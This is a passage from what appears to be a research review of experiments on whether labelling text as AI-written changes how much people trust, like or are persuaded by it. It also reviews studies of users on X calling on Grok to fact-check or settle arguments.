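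The influence of algorithmic advice also depends on who receives it. Suppose two friends are arguing in a group chat about Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo, and one of them posts a chatbot's verdict for Messi. The Ronaldo supporter already has an opinion and probably considers himself an expert, both of which make people discount algorithmic advice. He may also distrust the verdict because his opponent chose the source. A third friend who doesn't follow football has no opinion to defend and no stake in the argument. If the verdict persuades anyone, it will probably be her, especially if she thinks of AI as a kind of calculator. This prediction combines results from experiments on other tasks, none of which tested it.

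The age of this evidence is a serious problem. Most of the studies predate chatbots or used hypothetical algorithms that participants only read about. The model in the 2015 experiments was a statistical formula, and the "algorithm" in the 2019 advice experiments was an average of other people's guesses. The *Psychological Bulletin* meta-analysis covers articles only up to 2022, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year. People now have years of experience with products called AI, including their mistakes, so an AI adviser is no longer unfamiliar to them.

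A chatbot also gives people a fluent paragraph of reasons along with its answer, rather than just a number. A reader who comes to favour Messi after reading it may have found the reasons convincing without caring who wrote them. To measure the effect of the attribution, a researcher has to keep the paragraph the same and change only what readers are told about its author.

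## Experiments that change only the label on a text

In a label experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups that read the same text with different labels saying who wrote it. If the groups' reactions differ by more than chance would produce, the label must be the cause. Some researchers also vary who actually wrote the text, showing both human and machine writing under each label, so that they can separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label.

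Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, did this with relationship advice. People and GPT-4 had written short messages to a friend facing a possible breakup, in both cases trying to sound human. The researchers took the 50 most human-sounding messages from each source, and each participant rated five messages from this pool. In the first experiment, 641 people saw the messages labelled as human, labelled as AI or without a label. They said how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that they would be satisfied with the advice:

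| True author | Labelled human | No label | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

When all the messages were labelled truthfully, GPT-4's scored 0.27 higher than the human ones (3.91 against 3.64). The table separates this lead into the effect of the words and the effect of the label. When both sets were labelled human, GPT-4's messages scored 0.49 higher, and relabelling them as AI lowered their score by 0.22. The AI label lowered the human messages' score by only 0.12, so the label may matter more on some texts than on others. Experimenters can't detect this difference if all their texts have the same true author, a limitation that *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) finds in much of the earlier work on labels.

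GPT-4's messages outscored the human ones by far too much to be chance, but the differences between labels did not meet the strict threshold the researchers had set. Nearly a third of the original participants had also failed to recall their instructions, and the researchers dropped them. For the second experiment, with 500 people, they repeated the label on every page and added an icon. This time the AI label lowered satisfaction from 3.91 to 3.60. That drop was about half the gap between GPT-4's messages (4.05) and the human ones (3.46). The AI label also made people less likely to think the author shared the friend's feelings.

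A label's effect also depends on the text around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes an experiment in which people read identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. A post that begins "AI says" usually appears among posts by people, which is the kind of setting where the label lowered trust.

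### Changes of belief

The most direct test of deference is whether a label changes what people believe. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with arguments GPT-4o wrote for four policies on which few Americans hold firm views, such as paying college athletes and allowing drug imports. The 1,601 participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read the argument for it, and rated their support again. One group was told that an expert AI model had written the argument, another that a human policy expert had, and a third was not told who wrote it. About nine in ten people in the first two groups believed the label.

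The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label produced 1.04 points less support than the human label (95% confidence interval: 2.89 less to 0.80 more) and 0.11 points more than no label (1.73 less to 1.96 more). If the label "expert AI model" adds anything to an unsigned argument, it probably adds less than 2 points, or about a fifth of the arguments' average effect. The label made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the message was or to their willingness to share it. Older participants, however, were less persuaded by arguments with the AI label than by those with the human label.

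Gallegos and colleagues caution that their arguments relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which may persuade people whoever the author is. An AI label might do more to weaken a more personal appeal. They also chose topics on which people were easy to persuade, whereas people arguing about Messi and Ronaldo are usually hard to persuade.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Telling them that it was an AI did not change its persuasiveness, within equivalence limits the researchers had set in advance. Telling them about its persuasive intent and its instructions roughly halved its persuasiveness. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was worse at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they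 perceived it as politically biased. People seem to be more guarded when they suspect a motive than when they are told only that they are talking to an AI.

Two experiments on conspiracy theories used similar methods and got different results. In one, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief over two rounds of chat, introduced either as an AI or as an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and the introduction made no detectable difference to either drop. However, "expert" only implied a human, which weakens the comparison. In that group, 45% of people wrote comments showing that they thought they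 had talked to a person, while 21% suspected an AI. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected the AI label to make a chatbot better at reducing belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19, because people would feel less judged by a machine and consider it more neutral. Their 554 participants either discussed an unrelated topic or debated their theory with Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers presented as an AI or as a person (a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training). Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 with the human one. People also rated the supposed AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds.

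This is the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts, and the human identities weren't particularly expert. But the researchers had removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so those who remained in the human group may have been unusually trusting. They didn't filter the AI group this way. Within the AI group, people who believed more strongly that AI is good at discussing beliefs changed their minds more, but the researchers measured this belief after the debate, so being persuaded may have caused it. Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the earlier one because health is a more personal subject and people may have grown warier of chatbots.

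Other findings suggest that labelling a text as AI-written makes it less persuasive or has no effect. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human, especially when the human was described as an expert. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* summarises research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it. Boissin and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang that found no consistent advantage for human sources over AI ones in changing attitudes or behaviour.

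### Moral advice from a chatbot

Moral dilemmas are a better match for ranking questions, since no later event shows which answer was right. In December 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then gave participants one of these answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor", and asked whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. In a follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the same researchers also tried the advice with its reasons removed. The table gives the percentage of people who thought pushing the stranger was right:

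| Experiment | Stated adviser | Advised to push | Advised not to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, with reasons | Moral advisor | 72 | 17 | 55 |
| 2023, with reasons | ChatGPT | 63 | 25 | 38 |
| 2025, with reasons | Moral advisor | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| 2025, with reasons | ChatGPT | 70 | 27 | 43 |
| 2025, without reasons | Moral advisor | 78 | 19 | 59 |
| 2025, without reasons | ChatGPT | 77 | 23 | 54 |

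The advice had a large influence under either name. Krügel and colleagues treat the two sources as about equally influential, and none of their tests rules out chance as the explanation for the gap between them. But ChatGPT moved people less in all three comparisons, so it is quite possible that its name modestly reduces the advice's influence. The 2023 experiment also included a dilemma in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley, and there the two names had practically the same effect.

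The 2023 analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The 2025 analysis covers 1,269 people who passed the same check. These participants may have paid more attention to the label than people scrolling past a headline would.

Antoniou's model of how readers combine a source with a text predicts that a name matters most when people see a conclusion without reasons. But in these experiments the gap between the two names was smaller without reasons (5 points) than with them (14 points), although this difference could easily be chance. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice that lets them escape it. If so, the name matters little because people are hardly evaluating the adviser.

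People also don't seem to notice how much the advice sways them. In the 2023 experiment, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Yet the judgments they said they would have made leaned towards the advice they had received. Asking people whether "AI says" influences them is therefore a poor way to find out.

In the 2025 experiment, participants also rated the advisor's moral authority and the plausibility of the advice from 0 to 6. Among people who followed advice that came with reasons, ChatGPT scored lower than the moral advisor on authority (2.79 against 3.19) but higher on plausibility (4.31 against 3.79), even though the words were identical. The researchers interpret this as people justifying a judgment after making it. But these ratings come only from people who followed the advice. Someone who doubts a chatbot's authority may follow it only when the advice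 already seems plausible, which would produce the same pattern.

People can think less of a source and still be about as likely to follow its advice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports that learning an AI had written some advice lowered people's opinion of the source's competence but not their intention to use or share the advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, found that robot advisers shifted moral judgments as effectively as human ones, though people often moved back towards their first preference when they heard a different recommendation.

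### Liking and usefulness

Ratings of quality show a penalty for AI more often than measures of belief do. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 readers' letters to The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had answered them in the column, and the researchers had GPT-4 write replies in a similar style. They split 642 participants into three groups. One group saw only the letters and said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27.4% of the letters. The other two groups read both replies to each letter and picked the more useful one. The group that knew who had written each reply picked GPT-4's 46.8% of the time, and the group that did not know picked it 53.7% of the time.

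The jump from 27.4% to 46.8% may partly reflect the change of question, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. Wanting advice from a person isn't the same as finding a person's reply more useful. The comparison between the last two groups is cleaner because both answered the same question about the same replies. In that comparison, revealing who wrote each reply lowered GPT-4's share by about 7 percentage points.

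That loss could come from a penalty for the AI or a bonus for the expert. Participants also rated each reply's usefulness from 1 to 7, which helps separate the two. By the researchers' estimates, revealing who wrote each reply raised the expert's average from about 4.94 to 5.18 and lowered GPT-4's from about 5.05 to 4.90. The expert's gain was larger than GPT-4's loss, which, taken alone, could be due to chance. So the experiment is at least as much evidence that a human expert's name adds authority as that an AI's name removes it.

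A study of health messages found the same kind of reversal. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes work by Karinshak and colleagues that compared AI-written pro-vaccination messages with real ones from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. People rated the AI's messages higher when they did not know the sources, but preferred the CDC's when they did. The CDC is a well-known health authority, so this result too may be due as much to its name as to the AI's.

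Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of political messages don't reliably predict which messages will change their minds, which is a reason for caution about the penalties in this group and the satisfaction scores from the relationship experiments. A reader might give a chatbot's case for Messi a low rating and still come away thinking slightly better of him.

### Trust and bad arguments

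The largest label effect in any of these experiments came from the word "human". Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 Americans 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy. In one, the commenter argued that people in Nepal should go on fearing snakes because the tradition had kept them alive. Each participant saw one of five labels throughout, and rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5. They later rated their trust in the commenter and their overall opinion of the commenter on similar scales:

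| Label | Logic of fallacious comments | Trust | Overall opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 | 3.11 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 | 3.91 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 | 3.63 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 | 3.23 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 | 3.15 |

Compared with no label, labelling a bad argument as human raised its logic score by almost a full point, while labelling it as AI raised it by 0.13. Sound arguments got similar scores under every label. Participants who saw "human" or "human with AI assistance" finished about three minutes sooner on average, which suggests that they checked the reasoning less carefully. Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments to three language models, whose ratings hardly changed with the label.

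On this evidence, people read a text about as critically when they think an AI wrote it as when it is unsigned, and less critically when they think a person wrote it. An unsigned text isn't quite a neutral comparison, however. When Gallegos and colleagues asked their unlabelled group who had written the message, 39% said a human, 31% said an AI, and the rest were unsure. People in the fallacy experiment were also probably more alert than most readers of comment sections, because they had just read an introduction to logical fallacies and every second comment contained one.

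The result suggests that labels matter more when a text is weak, and most of the other experiments used strong ones. *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, a German experiment on nutrition advice, used only texts that a nutritional scientist had screened for quality. It acknowledges that trust might depend more on the label if the information were poor. A verdict on the greatest footballer without reasons is more like a weak text, because it gives the reader little to assess.

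### Perceived knowledge

A label could also change how much people think the source knows. Two papers by Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) and *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), appear to report the same experiment with 285 US adults. The researchers wrote advice for eight financial decisions in three styles: neutral and analytical, like an AI assistant's; structured around principles, like a certified planner's; and informal and based on experience, like an online forum's. For each decision, the facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation stayed the same across the three styles. Each piece of advice appeared with the matching label, a wrong label or no label.

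In a variation on the crossed design, the researchers varied only the writing style, since advice from real authors might also differ in substance. Without any labels, people rated the expert style above the AI style on eight of ten measures, by up to 0.60 standard deviations. The labels had narrower effects. An "expert" label raised people's estimate of how much the source knew, regardless of style, and the papers report no comparable gain from an "AI" label.

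Wrongly labelling AI-style advice as coming from an expert or a forum raised its ratings for overall quality and for how well it fitted the situation by 0.42 standard deviations each. Only the increase in quality suggests that hiding the AI source helped, because correctly labelling the same advice as AI also raised its rating for fit, by 0.40 standard deviations compared with no label. On that measure, people may simply have liked knowing where the advice came from.

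The researchers also found that differences between the writing styles were clearest when the text was labelled "AI". They suggest that people scrutinise a text more closely when they think a machine wrote it and defer more readily when they think an expert did, which agrees with the results on fallacies. They call this part of their analysis exploratory, and it needs repeating because the 285 people were spread over three styles and several labels.

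### Verdicts on news stories

Most of these experiments presented the AI as the author of a text. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger's *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) instead had it judge text written by others, which is closer to what people do when they post a chatbot's verdict. The researchers showed 1,000 people 21 political headlines. Some saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, on a scale from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Others saw political bias ratings from Ground News, a service that classifies news by political leaning, or the same ratings reversed, or no ratings at all.

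ChatGPT's verdicts had a strong effect. People rated headlines as most accurate when ChatGPT had rated them accurate, and as least accurate when it had rated them inaccurate. The effect was fairly even across the political spectrum, while conservatives in particular tended to discount the Ground News ratings. The numbers of likes and shares on a post made no reliable difference, although Sundar's bandwagon heuristic predicts that they would.

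The paper's title claims somewhat more than its results support. On average, the Ground News ratings raised perceived accuracy slightly more than ChatGPT's assessments did, and ChatGPT had the larger effect only on willingness to share. ChatGPT also assessed whether a headline was accurate, which bears directly on whether to believe it, unlike the political leaning that Ground News rated. Hoq and colleagues had no group that saw ChatGPT's assessments attributed to a human fact-checker, so the experiment can't show whether people were responding to ChatGPT's name or to the word "inaccurate".

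### How much the name adds on open questions

The experiments on conspiracy theories, fallacies and headlines used questions with better and worse answers, though experts sometimes disagree about what counts as a fallacy. The relationship messages, the trolley problem, the letters to The Ethicist and the policy questions had no agreed correct answer. On the policy questions, for example, people can accept the same facts about paying college athletes and still disagree about whether to do it. The financial decisions fall somewhere in between. None of the researchers asked a ranking question.

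On the questions without a correct answer, attributing a text to an AI never made it clearly more persuasive than attributing it to a person, and sometimes made people like it less. In the studies that tested it, the AI label also did no better than naming no author. Chatbots do persuade people, but mostly through what they write. The AI label itself adds little or no authority on average, while a human name, especially an expert's, sometimes adds a good deal to the same text.

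The lack of an advantage for text labeled as AI-written seems to conflict with the experiments by Logg and colleagues, in which people gave extra weight to an algorithm's advice. But those people saw only a number, while readers of a chatbot's paragraph can judge the text itself and now have experience with chatbots. Either difference could explain why the advantage disappeared, and no experiment has tested them separately.

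As with the bystanders who evaluated advice, an average effect near zero may hide opposite reactions to the label, and someone who posts a chatbot's verdict may have an audience of mostly AI enthusiasts or mostly sceptics. Participants with more favourable attitudes to AI rated the relationship advice higher, but they did so whichever label they saw.

Writing a text also differs from holding the opinion in it. The German nutrition study raises the possibility that some participants distinguish between a text's author and its sources. Someone who reads that ChatGPT wrote an article on vitamins may assume that the facts came from nutritionists and that the chatbot only wrote the sentences. "AI says Messi is the greatest", by contrast, presents the AI as the judge. Most label experiments tested attribution of authorship, so their null results apply less directly to attribution of opinions.

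The trolley experiment without reasons comes closest to the second kind, because participants saw only a recommendation presented as ChatGPT's own. It influenced them almost as much as a moral advisor's did. But every participant received advice from a named source, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same recommendation would have influenced them as much without one.

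## Grok as a referee in arguments on X

Since March 2025, users of the social network X have been able to call Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, into an argument and have it reply publicly in the thread. Unlike participants in a label experiment, these users decide when to consult the chatbot, and many have already taken a side.

To summon Grok, a user writes a post that includes "@grok", usually as a reply to somebody else. Grok's account then posts its answer underneath. Suppose someone posts that Cristiano Ronaldo is the greatest footballer ever, and a Messi supporter replies "@grok is this true?" Anyone who opens the thread and scrolls down to that reply can read Grok's answer, but people who only see the Ronaldo post in their feeds will miss it. (X also has a button that asks Grok to explain a post, but it opens a private chat.)

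### How many people see the answers

For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 pairs of user prompts and Grok replies from March to May 2025. About four in five prompts were replies in an existing thread. Grok usually answered within three minutes. Its median reply got 44 impressions (X's count of how often a post appears on someone's screen) and no likes, replies or reposts.

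*Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found even smaller audiences for Grok's replies in a sample of 41,735 English-language exchanges from August to November 2025. After 48 hours, half of the replies had 20 views or fewer, and 95.2% had no reposts. The posts that started the threads had a median of 39,304 views. Timing explains part of the difference, because people tagged Grok a median of 7.8 hours after the first post, when most readers had probably moved on. The people who tagged Grok also had fewer followers than those who started the threads.

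Most of Grok's verdicts therefore don't spread, but people on X still see its verdicts often. The Messi supporter who asks for a ruling will probably see it, and his opponent and a few onlookers may too. But the mean in the later study was 147 views, far above the median, so a minority of replies must account for most of the views. Grok also posted roughly 200,000 replies in English per day during that study, which at 147 views each comes to about 30 million views a day.

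View counts also leave out people who see an answer in a screenshot or a news story. A few of Grok's answers, such as those about Elon Musk and Jesus, reached many more people that way.

Grok gets more attention in busy threads. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 182,707 threads containing 1,098,394 posts, from March to early October 2025. Grok's replies in this dataset averaged 38.8 likes, about fifty times the average of 0.78 that Mei and colleagues found. The sampling probably explains much of this difference, because *@GROKSET* found threads by searching for Grok's replies, a method it acknowledges may favour busy or controversial conversations.

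Even in these threads, Grok's replies got an estimated 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's replies in the same thread, leaving out the post that started it. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that users treat Grok as a low-status utility that they consult but don't applaud. But getting fewer replies could also mean that people accepted Grok's ruling and had nothing to add. Likes are a better sign of approval, and the gap in likes is small.

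### What people ask Grok to do

Bobek and colleagues used a language model to assign one purpose to each prompt. Requests for information were the largest class, at 36.6%. In another 17.8%, users asked Grok to verify something, and 12.5% fell under "debate". Two research assistants labelled 500 of the exchanges as a check, and the model's labels matched theirs fairly well but far from perfectly.

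The debate class is the closest to refereeing. Its examples include "Who is right?" and a ranking question, "Who's the best football player, Messi or Ronaldo?" But the class also covers people who challenge a view or want arguments for their own, so the 12.5% is not an estimate of how often people ask Grok for a ruling, let alone a ranking.

People who used Grok more than once asked for different things:

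| Purpose of the prompt | Users with one prompt | Users with several |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 38.0% | 34.9% |
| Verification | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| Debate | 10.3% | 18.6% |

The debate figures in the table imply an overall share of about 14%, so one of the published numbers must be slightly wrong, but the difference between the groups is too large for that to matter. The paper describes use of Grok as shallow because 76.8% of users prompted it only once. However, the researchers had only a sample of Grok's replies, so a user who appears once may have asked many other questions. The table is better read as a comparison between heavy users and everyone else, in which heavy users were much more inclined to argue.

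Mei and colleagues used narrower categories and allowed an exchange to have more than one purpose. They classed 21.7% of exchanges as fact-checking, 18.9% as supporting one's own argument, 13.5% as debating with Grok itself, and 12.8% as asking for opinions or advice. Requests for opinions were more common in posts that started a thread. Fact-checking and arguing were more common deeper in a thread, where people were already disagreeing.

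"@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception, which was describing research by Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026). Their paper, *@Grok Is This True?*, counts fact-checking requests to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival company's AI search tool that also answers people on X. The latest version, from September 2026, is titled *Fact-checking using AI* and counts 1,555,275 requests in English between February and September 2025, down from 1,671,841 in the February 2026 version.

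The February version also reports that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Supporters of each party seem to prefer different chatbots. But both groups were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, so Republican users were not mainly using a chatbot to attack the other side.

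### The verdicts and their sources

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied Grok's answers to a 10% sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and included one of four phrases, such as "is this true". For the main analysis, they kept questions about posts that had started a thread and were still online. Grok had answered questions about 24,439 of these posts. It judged 40.0% of them true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0%, and declined to judge 2.1%.

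Grok gave a plain "true" or "false" almost four times in five and hardly ever refused to answer. Another language model, Claude, classified the answers, and two people also classified 100 of them. The two people agreed with each other on 84% and with Claude on 74%. Most disagreements were over which answers were mixed. But all three counted between 75 and 79 plain verdicts in the 100, so that share hardly depends on who classified the answers.

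Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no support. The human check covered the verdicts but not this part of the coding. Someone who reads that "reports confirm" a claim can't look up the reports, so they must search for themselves or trust Grok. On Antoniou's model, this should make Grok's name matter more, although a reader can ask it for a source in the next post.

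The quality of the verdicts also matters, because deferring to a reliable source can be sensible. In the February version of their paper, Renault and colleagues found that Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers on 54.5% of 100 sampled posts, the rate Bobek and colleagues cite. The fact-checkers agreed with each other on 64.0%. The September version uses 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. According to Wack and Warren, it reports that Grok-3, the model then behind the account, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

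Before this revision, a gap of almost ten points made Grok look clearly worse than a professional. The revised gap of 1.4 points means that Grok agrees with a professional about as often as another professional would. The fact-checkers disagreed about two times in five even though they had only three ratings to choose from (true, false and uncertain), which shows how hard these posts are to rate. A one-word verdict on such a post makes the question look more settled than it is, even if the verdict is as good as an expert's.

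Grok and Perplexity also disagreed with each other. In the February version, they gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false, so a user could get either verdict by choosing which chatbot to ask.

Chatbots find breaking news particularly difficult to check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the start of that conflict and found inaccurate and contradictory verifications by Grok. In February 2026, the British charity Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models neutrally worded questions about claims it was about to publish fact-checks on. It found multiple errors and concluded that chatbots are not a foolproof way to check claims, especially about fast-moving events.

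### The other referee on X

X already had Community Notes for settling disputes about facts. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and X displays a note directly beneath the post only if contributors with different rating histories find it helpful. A displayed note therefore has some agreement across camps, and everyone who sees the post can see it. Grok's answers have neither advantage, but they arrive much sooner. Among the posts that Bobek and colleagues studied, the first helpful note took a median of 21 hours to appear. In 85.7% of the cases where a post eventually got a helpful note, someone had asked Grok before it appeared.

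Most disputed posts never get a displayed Community Note. Wack and Warren found one on 3.3% of the posts that people had asked Grok about. X doesn't display notes that confirm a post is accurate, so a reader who doubts a true claim can get an answer from Grok but not from Community Notes.

Grok may also be drawing people away from the older Community Notes system. Indicator describes research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok launched in X's threads to project Community Notes activity without it. Over the next three months, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Something else that happened at the same time could have caused the shortfall, and Bobek and colleagues found no sign that posts with more Grok prompts later attracted more or fewer note requests.

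Community Notes has no procedure for deciding arguments about taste, such as whether Messi was better than Ronaldo, but Grok will answer anyone who asks.

### What Grok's name adds

Most of the label experiments described their source as "AI" or "ChatGPT", but Grok has a famous owner and a political reputation, both of which could affect how people take its answers. Renault and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,592 people in the United States, described in the February version of their paper. Fact-checks by the chatbots changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When the researchers disclosed which model had written a fact-check, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's.

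This experiment is direct evidence that a chatbot's name can change how people respond to a verdict. A similar partisan split could explain some of the near-zero averages in the label experiments. The result is also a reason to distinguish "Grok says" from "AI says". Reporting Grok's answer as "AI says" removes the name that divided the two parties in this experiment, so they might respond to it more similarly.

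Suspicion of bias is a plausible explanation, since it also made ChatGPT less persuasive when it argued against economic misconceptions. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports that Republicans in that experiment were initially more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. After warnings about bias raised this suspicion in both parties, the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. What people hear about a chatbot can evidently change how they see its politics, so the partisan response to Grok's name may not be permanent.

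Another pair of experiments found much less partisanship. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) used instructions and a restricted list of news sources to build chatbots that leaned left or right. The left-leaning one drew on outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the right-leaning one on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Across both experiments, 705 Americans rated how much they trusted political headlines, questioned a chatbot about each one, and rated it again. Participants used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

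Participants trusted false headlines less and true ones more after talking to either chatbot, even one whose politics they did not share. The chatbot's politics mattered only for true headlines far from the participant's own views, for which a politically distant chatbot raised trust less. Participants also changed their ratings when the chatbot was wrong or gave an inconclusive answer.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the experiment on Grok's name. He and colleagues gave their chatbots no famous brand or owner, and participants had to work out the politics from the sources and the tone. Participants also asked their own questions and read a full answer, usually with at least three citations, which is far more than most people get from Grok on X. A slanted answer may well persuade opponents through its content, while a notorious name puts some of them off before they consider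 the answer. Because no group saw the same answers attributed to a person, the changes in trust can't show how much people deferred to the chatbots because they were AI.

### Arbiter or ally

A user who tags Grok in an argument may want an arbiter, whose ruling she would accept even if it went against her, or an ally, whose answer she will use if it helps and dispute or ignore if it doesn't. She is deferring to Grok only if she wants an arbiter.

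Migliarini and colleagues describe users as invoking Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" in polarised debates. They base this on the most common subjects in the threads, which include Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. In one example, a user asks which of three Nigerian presidential candidates Grok would vote for, "considering strictly Competence, Capacity, and Credibility". Grok picks Peter Obi and says his cleaner record gives him a narrow edge. Unlike most people who ask ranking questions, the user names his criteria, but he doesn't say how much each one counts, which could decide the result when the edge is narrow.

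However, a thread's subject is weak evidence of what people wanted from Grok. A thread about Nigerian politics might contain a sincere request for guidance or an attempt to embarrass a rival's supporters. In another of the paper's examples, a user seems to be cross-examining Grok. The user asks why Musk is helping Turkey's government silence the opposition, which assumes that he is, then uses Grok's answers to press it on whether X is against freedom.

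Mei and colleagues read about 1,000 exchanges in context. Some users asked Grok to rule on rumours or on whether an image was real. Others asked questions that depend partly on values, such as how far colonialism had harmed Africans, or whether it was just to send Ukraine military aid if more people would die as a result. Users asked both kinds of question in much the same way. The researchers compare some of these requests to inviting an expert onto a news programme, because the user seemed to want an audience to hear the answer.

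In other exchanges, people began with phrases like "isn't it the case that" and clearly expected Grok to agree. Some quoted an earlier answer from Grok to support a point. One user repeatedly asked for the names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten at a time, and used the lists to build an argument rather than asking Grok to settle one.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a user wants information from Grok or support for their own argument. This was one of the researchers' common disagreements when they sorted exchanges by the role Grok played. Any estimate of how often users seek support is therefore approximate, including the figure of 18.9% of exchanges.

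Insincere questions also complicate the counts. Wack and Warren had Claude classify whether each person was really asking for verification, and it labelled 24.4% of the queries as rhetorical or as containing no real question. Someone who writes "@grok is this true?" under an obvious joke isn't looking for a ruling or for support. Indicator's *who gets grokked the most* introduces a public tracker of the posts that attract the most such requests, on the grounds that many requests are a good sign of viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim, whatever Grok answers. Tagging Grok can publicly express doubt, which other readers will notice even if they never see Grok's answer.

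Grok also doesn't reliably side with the person who asks it. Counting each query separately, 46.9% of its plain verdicts in Wack and Warren's sample were "true". If people who ask whether a post is true mostly doubt it, Grok disagreed with them nearly half the time. Mei and colleagues found little flattery of users and report that Grok often defended its position when challenged. This should make it more useful as a referee, since other people would have no reason to trust its verdicts if it always agreed with whoever asked.

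But users can choose which answers to keep. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes an argument over a claim comparing the states of Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. The woman who made the claim replied to her critics with a screenshot of a Grok answer that seemed to confirm it. Someone then asked Perplexity, and its answer was also that the claim was true. Another user worded the question differently and got a different response from Perplexity, and a further prompt produced the objection that a direct comparison might be misleading. No one in this account treated the first answer as final. The public setting helped because opponents could see the question and ask a better one, which they can't do when someone consults a chatbot privately.

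Users can also be selective by deleting posts. About 15% of the Grok replies that Mei and colleagues collected were no longer available 48 hours later, and in most of the cases they checked, the user's own post was gone too. Some of these users may have deleted their posts because they disliked Grok's answer, although people delete posts for many reasons.

On balance, the arbiter reading fits most of the ordinary requests, which come from people who want to know something and have no visible stake in the answer. Republicans, too, asked more about posts by Republicans, which supports this reading, though the pattern may partly reflect how many widely seen posts come from that side. The ally reading fits better in the middle of arguments, where requests for support are more common, and for heavy users, who debate nearly twice as often as others. A better test would be what people do after Grok's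 answer goes against them. Many of those who argued with Grok or insulted it clearly did not accept its answer, but people who do accept an answer often have no reason to post again, so public threads tend to understate how often people accept one.

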